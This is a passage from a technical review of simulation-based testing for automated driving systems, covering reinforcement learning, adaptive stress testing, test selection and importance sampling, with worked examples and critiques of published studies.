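The searches above usually fix the whole test case before the run starts. This becomes impractical when the other driver can change speed and direction throughout. With two controls and ten decisions a second, a ten-second cut-in has 200 parameters. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent, here the software controlling the other road users, to choose one action at a time. The agent receives a reward after each action and learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. A longer scenario does not add parameters to the agent, and the agent can react to the tested vehicle. However, reinforcement learning needs a lot of training and a simulator that can run one step at a time.

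Reinforcement learning does not always beat random testing. Haq and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, MORLOT, found more violations than random tests of TransFuser, a driving model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 20 four-hour runs per method on each of three routes. They found that the published code, by default, did not use the simulator's collision sensors and counted a collision only when the calculated distance reached zero. In many actual collisions the calculated distance stayed just above zero, so random testing appeared to find few.

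With the sensors on, random testing found an average of 6.2, 15.4 and 5.3 violations on the three routes, and MORLOT found 6.2, 16.4 and 5.5. The number of requirements violated did not differ significantly either. MORLOT stores what it learns in tables, so it has to divide each of 19 continuous variables into bins. Even five bins each would give 19 trillion combinations, far more than an agent can visit in four hours. When Giamattei and colleagues replaced the tables with a neural network and pursued one kind of failure at a time, their agent significantly outperformed random testing.

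### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable crash, whereas a search for the smallest gap can find one that would almost never happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

The search controls the disturbances: everything uncertain in the simulation, such as the other driver's braking and the errors in the sensors. Once it has fixed these, the run always has the same outcome. It looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_T that maximises

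p(a₁ | s₀) × p(a₂ | s₁) × … × p(a_T | s_(T−1))

subject to the run ending in a crash, where s_t is the situation after step t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which reinforcement learning can maximise one step at a time. The reward is

- 0 when the vehicle crashes
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the remaining distance in metres, if the run ends without a crash
- log p(a | s) at every other step

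The large penalty gives any crash a higher total than no crash, and the distance term guides early attempts towards a crash. The most probable crash has the highest total.

This example uses the cut-in at 20 m with a closing speed of 8 m/s, and the same ADS as before. It assumes that in each second the other driver has a 5% chance of braking at 4 m/s² and otherwise holds speed, and that the sensors have a 1% chance of missing the car. The ADS starts braking one second after it detects the car. The table shows the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over every second until the crash.

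| Disturbance in the first second | Outcome | Probability of the sequence | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 m left | 83% | About −16,700 |
| Other driver brakes | Crash | 4.4% | −3.1 |
| Sensors miss the car | Crash | 0.8% | −4.8 |
| Both | Crash | 0.05% | −7.7 |

The search should therefore return the crash in which the other driver brakes. An engineer who wants to see the sensor failure has to exclude that crash and search again.

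Koren and colleagues replaced the exact log probability, log p, with −log(1 + M), where M measures how many standard deviations the disturbances are from their expected values. This changes how sequences of disturbances are ranked. One step with M = 3 receives the same penalty as two steps with M = 1, although the two mild steps are about 33 times as likely under their bell-curve model. The method can therefore return a sudden, violent disturbance when a gentler one was more probable. The model also assumes that a pedestrian, on average, holds course whatever the car does.

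One study tested a simple driving model approaching a crossing with one or two pedestrians. Deep reinforcement learning took 800,000 to 1 million simulator steps per scenario and found crashes that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions. An average run of tree search took about 18,500 steps to find a crash in the easiest scenario and 16 million in the hardest, so deep reinforcement learning did not always take fewer steps. The paper reports 1.85 million to 1.6 billion steps for tree search because it multiplies these averages by 100.

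The early version also had to train again for each starting position. At 800,000 steps each, 1,000 variants of the cut-in would take 800 million steps. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) revised the solver to avoid this retraining. Lee also describes a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not another, which would suit a comparison between two software releases.

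### Could the vehicle have avoided the crash?

The main objection to all these searches is that many of the crashes they find are not useful for evaluating the ADS. In two of the three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested, the pedestrian was to blame. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the standard method with two cars and two pedestrians to find 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

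The simplest remedy is to limit what the other road users may do. Engineers can cap their acceleration or rule out whole types of crash. The language-model prompt in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) excludes crashes in which another vehicle hits the tested one from behind. This exclusion can hide a real fault, because an ADS that brakes for no reason may cause such a crash. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) examined 319 rear-end crashes between ADS-equipped and human-driven vehicles. The human-driven vehicle hit the ADS-equipped one from behind in 79% of them, so the same exclusion would remove most of these crashes from a test set.

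A second approach is to calculate the hardest cases that a vehicle could in theory handle. CCTest, another method in the review by Song and colleagues, does this using braking and acceleration limits. For a vehicle that reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s², the smallest manageable gap in the cut-in is v + v²/16, or 12 m at a closing speed of 8 m/s and 29 m at 15 m/s. Tests with gaps just above these values are difficult, but the vehicle can in theory still avoid a collision. The practitioners rated this method highly because differences between systems show most clearly near the limit.

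Corso and colleagues designed the search's reward to account for whether the vehicle was at fault. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes unsafe. The search counted a crash only if the vehicle had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. In most of the crashes it found, the vehicle behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time. In one, sensor noise kept the vehicle from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

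CARS, a method published in May 2026, compares the ADS with a careful human driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, describe three stages:

1. A classifier scores every nearby vehicle on 13 features, such as distance and closing speed, and picks the likeliest attacker. It updates the scores at every step but switches attackers only after five consecutive steps in favour of another vehicle.
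2. A diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic generates the attacker's movements, after reinforcement learning has tuned it to approach the tested vehicle and collide.
3. The software replays each crash with the attacker's path unchanged and a reference driver in place of the ADS. If the reference driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes it to the ADS.

The main reference is a model of the "careful and competent" driver in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The team compared CARS with three other generators on nuScenes and counted movement as infeasible if it exceeded set limits on acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

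| Method | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Time steps with infeasible movement |
|---|---|---|
| Strive | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The low figure for Strive fits Peng and colleagues' finding that its attackers hardly react before impact. The result for CARS depends on the reference driver. It was 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with RSS, and 73.8% of the crashes were avoided by all three reference drivers. In the earlier cut-in, for example, if the other driver brakes in the first second, a reference driver who brakes at 8 m/s² avoids the crash with 1 m to spare, but one limited to 6 m/s² still crashes.

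The share of crashes that the reference driver would avoid also depends on the ADS under test. At 88.7%, the reference driver would avoid 887 of 1,000 crashes. If a better ADS avoided 800 of those 887 and none of the others, the same generator would leave 200 crashes, of which the reference driver would avoid only 87, or 44%. Xiao and colleagues found similar shares with two other planners (87.8% and 86.0%), but all three were research planners.

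The attacker's reward has no term for responsibility, so the search does not directly favour avoidable crashes. The check for avoidability comes afterwards and assumes that the attacker would have driven the same path if the tested vehicle had braked earlier. The reference drivers can only brake, which probably explains part of the fall to 57.5% on German roundabouts, where conflicts come from the side. The experiments included no pedestrians or cyclists.

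Avoidability also differs from legal fault. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports several crashes, including at a roundabout, in which an open-source ADS had the right of way and did not yield. A filter based on traffic law might discard these crashes, but engineers should keep them because a careful driver would often have braked.

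### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Another objection is that these searches target the wrong scenarios. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should check basic driving skills as well as extreme cases.

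They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding for the figure, but that paper's main text does not state it. The closest numbers it gives are that about 5% of the crashes happened at roadworks or earlier traffic incidents and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both from 100% leaves about 93%, which may be where the claim comes from.

This is weak evidence about ADSs. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise. Some of the ADS-equipped vehicles were under manual control, including 72% of those that hit a human-driven vehicle from behind. "Inattention" is a category for human drivers, and it might not include crashes in which an ADS misjudged a gap. The definition of "unusual" is also narrow, since 11% of the crashes happened in rain. A car cutting in 12 m ahead on a dry road would count as ordinary, although it is the kind of case a search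 looks for.

Even if the 93% figure were right, unusual conditions could still be more dangerous than ordinary ones. If they made up 1% of miles driven and 7% of crashes, their crash rate per mile would be about 7.5 times as high as elsewhere. The advice from Liu and colleagues is still sound, because most of the failures SafePlanner found came from everyday tasks such as turning at a junction or moving off after a stop sign. A search that rewarded only violent manoeuvres could easily have missed them.

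### Signs of a poor search

Duplicate failures are the easiest sign to spot when a search is no longer finding new causes of failure. A search that has found one way to cause a crash tends to repeat it with slightly different parameter values. Engineers should group failures by root cause before counting them, as Kim and colleagues did, and then plot the number of distinct causes against computing time. If the curve has flattened, continuing the same search is unlikely to help, though a different search still might.

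A search can keep finding the same type of failure even when the individual runs look different. Corso and colleagues added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. Of the 25 failures then found, pedestrians still caused 15, six were collisions between the two cars, and in four the car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian. The effective number of types, the measure of diversity used earlier for generated crashes, rose from 1 to 2.6, compared with about 11 for SafePlanner's 15 causes.

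**Simulator exploits** are failures that occur only in the simulator. If it runs ten steps a second, two cars closing at 15 m/s get 1.5 m nearer between steps, so they can overlap before the simulator registers contact. A search that rewards crashes will find such a flaw repeatedly. Rerunning each failure with shorter time steps, small changes to the starting positions and, if possible, a second simulator will expose many of these exploits.

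SafePlanner's failure rate of 2.5% doesn't measure how often the vehicle would crash on the road, and neither does the 40% crash rate in the earlier search's cut-ins. The number of times a search finds a fault also doesn't show how important the fault is. In SafePlanner's 20,635 tests, the vehicle hit a stopped car only twice, but traffic stops ahead of a vehicle many times a day, so this fault might cause more crashes on the road than one the search found 68 times.

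Adaptive stress testing uses probabilities, but it returns one sequence at a time. In the cut-in example, the most likely crash sequence has a probability of 4.4%, while all the crash sequences together have a probability of about 6%. Both figures apply only to a cut-in with a gap of 20 m and a speed of 8 m/s. To estimate crashes per mile, a tester also needs to know how often each combination of gap and speed occurs and how likely a crash is in each.

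## Choosing which test cases to run

Recordings, generators and searches can fill a library with millions of test cases, far more than a team can run for every software release. The best way to choose among them depends on what the engineers want to find out.

### Four ways to rank the same library

Selection by exposure takes the most common cases first. Selection by severity takes the most dangerous, for example those that require the hardest braking. Selection by novelty takes the cases least like any already run, based on the distance between their parameter values. Selection by expected information takes the cases whose results are hardest to predict. If p is the predicted chance of failure, the expected information in bits is

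H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and close to 0 when the result is almost certain.

The table below ranks five hypothetical cut-ins by each criterion. As in the earlier search example, the tested vehicle starts braking after one second and decelerates at 6 m/s².

| Cut-in (gap, closing speed) | Exposure per million miles | Required braking, m/s² | Distance to nearest tested case | Predicted chance of failure | Information, bits |
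|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 m, 4 m/s | 900 (1st) | 0.2 (5th) | 0.1 (5th) | 0.1% | 0.01 (5th) |
| B: 20 m, 8 m/s | 60 (2nd) | 1.6 (3rd) | 0.8 (3rd) | 3% | 0.19 (3rd) |
| C: 18 m, 10 m/s | 8 (3rd) | 2.8 (2nd) | 0.4 (4th) | 45% | 0.99 (1st) |
| D: 12 m, 12 m/s | 0.5 (5th) | 6.0 (1st) | 1.5 (2nd) | 98% | 0.14 (4th) |
| E: 25 m, 5 m/s, motorcycle in rain | 2 (4th) | 0.5 (4th) | 3.2 (1st) | 10% | 0.47 (2nd) |

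A team with time for one test would run a different case under each criterion. Case A ranks first by exposure, but the vehicle will almost certainly pass it. Only 0.5% of cases in the cut-in distribution fitted earlier required more than 3 m/s², so 300 cases drawn by exposure would include one or two of them. Case D ranks first by severity, but the gap closes before the vehicle starts to brake, so a crash would reveal little about the software. Case E ranks first by novelty because nobody has tested its condition, but selecting by novelty also tends to turn up tracking errors, which produce unusual parameter values. Case C ranks first by expected information because it lies close to the line between passing and failing. This last ranking depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions, so E would fall to the bottom if the model wrongly gave it a 0.1% chance of failure.

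Published methods often combine criteria. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one method that favours varied roads and short running times, and another that considers diversity, difficulty and the likelihood of a collision. A simpler option is to divide the budget between criteria and record which one selected each case. The cases drawn by exposure can then be used to estimate the failure rate without correction, while the others mainly help find faults.

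### Surrogate models and active learning

Expected information requires a prediction for every case in the library. A surrogate model can provide this cheaply, and active learning improves it as testing continues:

1. Engineers run a small set of cases spread across the parameter range.
2. They train the surrogate on the results.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome of every remaining case.
4. Engineers run the cases near the pass/fail boundary or with the most uncertain predictions.
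5. They add the results to the training data and repeat from step 2.

Active learning uses the same kind of surrogate as the Bayesian optimisation described earlier, but to locate the boundary rather than the worst outcome. A negative gap means a crash. If the surrogate predicts a smallest gap of μ with a standard deviation of σ, and its prediction errors are normally distributed, the chance that it wrongly predicts whether there is a crash is Φ(−|μ|/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

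| Predicted smallest gap | Search score, μ − 2σ | Chance that the predicted verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m ± 0.5 m | 1 m | 0.003% |
| 4 m ± 3 m | −2 m | 9% |
| −0.2 m ± 0.5 m | −1.2 m | 34% |
| −6 m ± 1 m | −8 m | Almost 0 |

The search would run the last case first because it has the lowest score, even though a crash there is almost certain. Active learning would first run the third case, where the predicted verdict is little better than a guess.

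Surrogates can greatly reduce the amount of simulation needed. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports finding groups of critical cases up to 100 times more efficiently than brute-force simulation, even after the number of parameters increased from three to six. But brute force is an easy baseline to beat, and a surrogate can save time by repeatedly finding the same kind of failure.

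Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran an evolutionary search on two driving systems in three scenarios, six times per method. The surrogate version skipped the detailed simulation whenever the predicted score, plus or minus the surrogate's average error, fell entirely on one side of the pass/fail threshold. Their own method, SimFusion, predicted whether a fast, simple simulator would give the same pass/fail result as the detailed one, and used the fast one if so. They grouped the failures from all methods into clusters of similar behaviour and counted how many clusters each method reached.

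| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76 failures, 60% of clusters | 164 failures, 11% | 247 failures, 94% |
| Cut-in | 129 failures, 83% | 88 failures, 17% | 177 failures, 100% |
| Motorway lane change | 16 failures, 77% | 37 failures, 55% | 44 failures, 88% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate version found twice as many failures per run as the detailed simulator alone, but far fewer kinds of failure. One likely reason is that the method uses the same average error everywhere, so it can be overconfident in regions with little training data. The training data were also limited, since the team had only 592 scenarios for all three experiments.

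SimFusion used 31% fewer detailed simulations than the search that used only detailed simulations (3,085 against 4,500), but it also missed failures. The team reran a sample of cases that had passed in the fast simulator, this time in the detailed one, and 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the lane change. If the pedestrian sample was representative, SimFusion missed up to about 200 failures in that scenario and found 1,481. A "failure" there included passing within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving, so many of these were near misses.

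A surrogate trained on one vehicle may also predict another badly. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, studied this problem in two simulated games and a walking robot. Their program mostly ran cases that the surrogate predicted would fail, but drew a set share at random from the ordinary distribution. In one game, the surrogate's average precision started at 0.08. After 150,000 tests it reached 0.13 with no random cases and 0.16 when a fifth of the cases were random. Without random cases, the tests gave little information about failures that the surrogate did not already predict. With only 10,000 tests, a weighted mix of three surrogates did better than retraining one. However, the team had trained one of the three on the tested agent itself, an advantage that a tester of a new vehicle would lack.

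When only a few tests can be run, some researchers choose the whole test set in advance. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) selects a few cut-ins that are similar to as much of the range as possible and weights each result by how much of the range that cut-in represents. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) trains a neural network to judge that similarity. Both papers give an upper limit on the estimate's error. The first paper's limit depends on assumptions about the surrogates, so it may not hold for a vehicle that behaves unlike any of them. Developers can also tune their vehicles to a fixed set, a weakness that Riedmaier and colleagues described.

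### Re-testing after a software update

After a software update, engineers have test results for the old version and need to decide which cases to rerun. One approach is to start with the cases that the old version only narrowly passed. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) tested this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, using simulated versions of seven vehicles. The old software passed all 224 test cases. Their tool, CRISP, ranks the cases by how close the old version came to breaking a requirement, such as staying 20 m behind the car in front.

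CRISP can also skip cases. If the seven vehicles had similar safety margins in a scenario, it tests only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to the other six. The table below shows the results with the loosest definition of "similar".

| Update | Cases that now fail | Failing cases missed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control has 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 7 | 26% |
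| Cruise control follows at 10 m instead of 20 m and brakes less hard | 23 of 133 | 1 | 26% |
| Lane keeping has 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 6 | 30% |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 | 30% |
| Lane keeping receives a tenth of the road-curvature signal | 7 of 91 | 0 | 30% |

Altogether, CRISP missed 31 of the 134 failures (23%). More than half of the missed failures came from the fourth update, which affected the vehicles differently, so one vehicle's result did not reliably predict the others. With a stricter definition, CRISP found every failure caused by the two cruise-control updates and still saved time. The savings are hard to reconcile with the method, since running one vehicle out of seven should remove far more than 30% of the work.

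Ranking alone carries less risk because every case eventually runs. CRISP's ranking reached the first failure after three tests on average, compared with 5.3 in random order. For the second update, however, it took nine tests, while random order took 2.8. The updates were drastic changes to two driver-assistance functions. A routine release of a full ADS might cause fewer failures, and they might be harder to predict.

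Safety margins from earlier runs can't reveal a new fault in a case that used to pass easily, so engineers should also rerun a random sample of the easy cases. If all 300 cases in a sample pass, the 3/n rule from the road-test calculation gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the easy cases now fail. A library with a million easy cases could still contain about 10,000 failures.

To check a repair, engineers need variants of the original failure. Suppose an update shortens the vehicle's delay before braking from 1 second to 0.95 seconds. Case C then passes with 0.2 m to spare (18 − 9.5 − 8.3), but the same cut-in at 17 m still causes a crash. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) generates variants that share the root cause of a known failure. By rerunning them, engineers can see whether the update removed the fault, reduced it or only changed the conditions that trigger it. Researchers have also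 begun to compare selection tools directly. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition of a contest in which five tools selected simulation tests for self-driving cars.

### The Behavioral Competency Test

A third party that wants to certify a vehicle has a different problem, since it may have no earlier results and no access to the software. Liu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Competency Test for this purpose, on the model of a human driving test. Each competency is a skill such as responding to a cut-in. For the cut-in test, the team worked in four steps:

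1. They described each cut-in by the gap and relative speed at the moment the other car starts to move sideways. That car then holds its speed whatever the tested vehicle does.
2. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2 to find which combinations occur in real traffic.
3. They graded each combination by the braking it requires, compared with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins.
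4. They chose 36 cases, with more from the riskier grades, and ran each three times. A collision in any run fails the competency.

About 80% of the human drivers braked harder than 0.27 m/s², 10% harder than 1.96 m/s² and 1% harder than 4.41 m/s². These values separate the trivial, low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk grades. A case that requires braking harder than 7.06 m/s², the assumed limit of tyre grip on a dry road, counts as infeasible. The team took no cases from the trivial or infeasible grades. The grades do not seem to allow for reaction time. Cut-in D, which requires 6 m/s², would therefore count as feasible, although a vehicle that took a second to react could not avoid the crash.

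Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in a simulation of a test site in Michigan. The ADS passed six of the 14 competencies.

| Competency | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 36 | 0 of 108 |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0 of 120 |
| Vehicle drifting into the lane, same direction | 36 | 0 of 108 |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 of 150 |
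| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0 of 252 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0 of 120 |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 7 of 273 (2.6%) |
| Vehicle turning right across the path | 72 | 6 of 216 (2.8%) |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 36 of 111 (32.4%) |
| Vehicle entering the roundabout | 74 | 102 of 222 (45.9%) |
| Vehicle turning left across the path | 99 | 165 of 297 (55.6%) |
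| Oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 | 109 of 153 (71.2%) |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78 of 99 (78.8%) |

Many of the failures happened in easy cases. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the vehicle crashed in 21 of 27 low-risk runs. It started braking 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out, and it usually braked too gently. At a crosswalk, it reacted within 1.5 seconds and never crashed. The tests bypassed perception and gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so poor sensing cannot explain the difference.

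Autoware.Universe did not steer away from the oncoming vehicle in its lane in any of the 153 runs. Of the 44 runs without a collision, 24 ended before the two vehicles met, and in the other 20 the oncoming vehicle left just enough room to pass. In two low-risk cases in the roundabout, the tested vehicle braked for no good reason and another car hit it from behind. A test set that excluded rear-end crashes would have missed this fault.

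Some passes are also weak evidence of skill. The vehicle braked at about 2 m/s² in every cut-in, regardless of how much braking the situation required. The team had graded at least 43 of the 108 cut-in runs as high-risk, but the braking required during the runs exceeded 2 m/s² in only two of them and reached the high-risk range in one. Autoware.Universe did not collide when another vehicle drifted into its lane, but in 31 runs it ended up partly alongside that vehicle.

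The team also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on a real track. It passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning vehicle and five with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. If the team had drawn five cases at random from a scenario, five passes would rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence.

### What the 95% confidence means

The team reports a 95% confidence level for the cut-in test. It rests on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Each passed case therefore covers a neighbourhood of gaps and speeds around it, with a radius of 1 divided by the case's risk score, so harder cases cover less. Liu and colleagues define the confidence after n passed cases as

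Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(c) q(c) dc

Here c is a combination of gap and speed, p(c) is the chance of a hidden failure at c given the cases already passed, and q(c) is a weight that is larger for easier cases. The integral covers the neighbourhoods of the passed cases.

Suppose these neighbourhoods cover equal areas of low, medium and high risk, with risk scores of 1, 2 and 4. The weights are then 57%, 29% and 14%. If the chances of a hidden failure are 2%, 5% and 15%, the confidence is

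1 − (0.57 × 0.02 + 0.29 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0.15) = 95%

The vehicle could therefore reach 95% confidence while failing in 15% of the high-risk area.

The probabilities of hidden failures are assumptions. In the cut-in example, the team sets the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case to 1, so the formula, taken literally, gives 100% confidence after a single pass. The reported 95% may instead mean that the neighbourhoods cover 95% of the range, but their size also depends on the chosen risk scores. Halving every score would double each neighbourhood's radius and quadruple its area, so about nine cases could cover what 36 did, with no new evidence about the vehicle.

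The team's own results show how the assumption can fail. When a vehicle turned right across its path, Autoware.Universe crashed only if the initial time to collision was between 1.14 and 1.25 s, although the tests extended to 5.5 s. It did not brake in any of the six crashes. In one case it crashed at 1.25 s, but in two repeats at 1.26 to 1.28 s it braked and avoided contact, so passing at 1.26 s did not guarantee passing at 1.25 s.

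Only three of the 72 cases exposed this fault. If a failure region covers the same share of the range (about 4%), 36 randomly chosen cases have a 22% chance of missing it. If the region covers 1%, the chance is 70%. Repeating each case three times does little to reduce these chances, because the repeats stay close to the same gap and speed. Three repeats can also be too few to catch variation between runs, which is their purpose. A case that fails one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three.

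Random selection would have let the tester state a confidence level without the neighbourhood assumption. If a tester draws 36 cases at random and the vehicle passes them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 8% of the range. That is a much weaker claim than "95% confidence" may suggest. Carefully spaced cases can be better than random ones at finding failures if the failures occur in large, connected regions.

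Neither figure gives an upper limit for the crash rate on the road. Liu and colleagues state that the competency test does not sample cases by how often they occur or estimate a crash rate. They leave that to a separate Driving Intelligence Test. Even if the 36 cut-ins had been a random sample of real traffic, the 8% limit would allow one crash every three and a half hours at the earlier example's rate of 3.6 cut-ins per hour. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, a tester would need about 3 million crash-free cut-ins, sampled according to how often they occur in traffic.

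## Estimating the crash rate from accelerated tests

If 3 million cut-ins were simulated in the proportions found in traffic, most would be uneventful. Importance sampling avoids this by running dangerous cases far more often than they occur and counting each crash as a fraction of a crash to compensate. This can cut the number of tests by a factor of thousands, but the estimate depends on knowing how often each case occurs in real traffic.

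### The weight P(x)/q(x)

Let x be one trial, P(x) the probability that ordinary driving produces it, and P(A | x) the chance that the vehicle crashes in it. The crash rate per trial is

P(A) = Σ P(A | x) × P(x)

The simplest way to estimate the crash rate is to draw n trials from P(x) and calculate the fraction that end in a crash. If the true rate is p, the standard error relative to p is √((1 − p)/(np)). At a rate of 1 in 10 million, even 10 million trials give a standard error as large as the rate, and 37% of such tests would produce no crashes. *Safe Start* (2026) explains that relative error matters here because an estimate of zero is very close to the true rate in absolute terms but gives no idea of the rate's size.

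Importance sampling draws the trials from another distribution, q(x), that contains more dangerous cases. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(A) = Σ P(A | x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The tester therefore draws trials from q, weights each crash by P(x)/q(x), and divides the sum of the weights by the number of trials. The equation holds only if q(x) is above zero for every trial that can occur in traffic and end in a crash.

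Suppose that dangerous cut-ins occur in 1 of 100,000 trials, that 1% of them end in a crash, and that no other trial does. The true rate is 1 in 10 million. The tester makes dangerous cut-ins occur in 10% of trials, so each has a weight of

0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001

In 10,000 tests, about 1,000 contain a dangerous cut-in and 10 end in a crash. The estimate is

10 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

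Ten crashes give a standard error of about 32%. Plain sampling would need 100 million trials to produce as many.

Now suppose the recordings missed two-thirds of the dangerous cut-ins, so that such cut-ins actually occur in 3 of 100,000 trials. The correct weight is 0.0003 and the true rate is 3 in 10 million, but the tester still estimates 1 in 10 million. More tests would not correct this error. A million tests would produce about 1,000 crashes and a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.06 in 10 million, which excludes the true rate.

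### Choosing what to sample more often

The ideal q is proportional to P(A | x) × P(x), which would make every test a crash with the same weight. But using it would require knowing the answer in advance, so testers approximate it with a surrogate model. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes the usual two stages, in which engineers fit a surrogate to find where failures are likely and then use it to build q.

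The surrogate's errors do less harm if the full simulator is used to determine whether each trial ends in a crash. A poor surrogate then wastes tests, but the estimate is still right on average as long as q includes every kind of crash. If the surrogate also determines the outcomes, its mistakes directly affect the estimate. For example, if all crashes have equal weight and the surrogate classifies a tenth of them as passes but no passes as crashes, the estimate is 10% too low. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) mathematically separates the two errors into a bias from misclassified outcomes and a sampling error that depends on how well q covers the failures.

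*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) compares plain and importance sampling on a simple cruise-control problem, in which one car has to brake behind another. The failures were in a small region at the edge of the range of starting conditions. Running ten times as many tests reduced the error by a factor of about three with plain sampling and almost ten with importance sampling. However, the experiment treated all starting conditions as equally likely, so it estimated the share of starting conditions that lead to failure, not the crash rate in traffic.

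### Why weights become unreliable on long drives

A cut-in has a few parameters, but a drive through traffic contains thousands of decisions by other drivers. Its weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

W = P(u₀ | s₀)/q(u₀ | s₀) × P(u₁ | s₁)/q(u₁ | s₁) × …

Here s is the traffic situation at each step and u is what the other drivers do next. Suppose that each ratio is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. After 10 steps, the weights are so uneven that it takes about nine runs to match the precision of one equally weighted run. After 100 steps, it takes about five billion, because a few very large weights determine the result.

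Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by leaving almost all the traffic alone. Any step at which the drivers behave naturally has a ratio of 1 and drops out of the product. At each step, their program calculates a criticality V for every possible manoeuvre of every nearby vehicle. This is the manoeuvre's natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash with a surrogate for the tested vehicle. The program changes only the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest total criticality C, and only if that total is above a threshold. It draws that vehicle's next manoeuvre from

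q(u) = εP(u) + (1 − ε) × V(u)/C

where ε is between 0 and 1. The table below applies this with ε = 0.5 to the driver in the neighbouring lane from the earlier example of a traffic model. The crash chances are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Crash chance with surrogate | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 97% | 0 | 48.5% | 2.0 |
| Move into a long gap | 2.9% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 0.23 |
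| Cut in closely | 0.1% | 10% | 38.8% | 0.0026 |

Close cut-ins happen almost 400 times as often in the accelerated tests as in traffic, so each has a very small weight in the crash-rate estimate. The term εP(u) keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, including those that the surrogate predicts to be harmless, and limits the ratio at each step to at most 1/ε.

In 2021, Feng and colleagues tried this on two simulated driving models in motorway traffic. They changed only 1.7% of the manoeuvres around the tested vehicle for the first model and 1.5% for the second, or about six per mile. Estimating the first model's crash rate to a set precision took 43.9 million plain tests or 114,000 to 185,000 accelerated ones, depending on ε. For the second model, it took 141 million plain tests or 2,270 to 9,400 accelerated ones. Each test covered only 400 m. A 25 km trip would include about 100 changed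 manoeuvres, and with ε = 0.5 the weight could in principle double at each of them.

### Dense reinforcement learning

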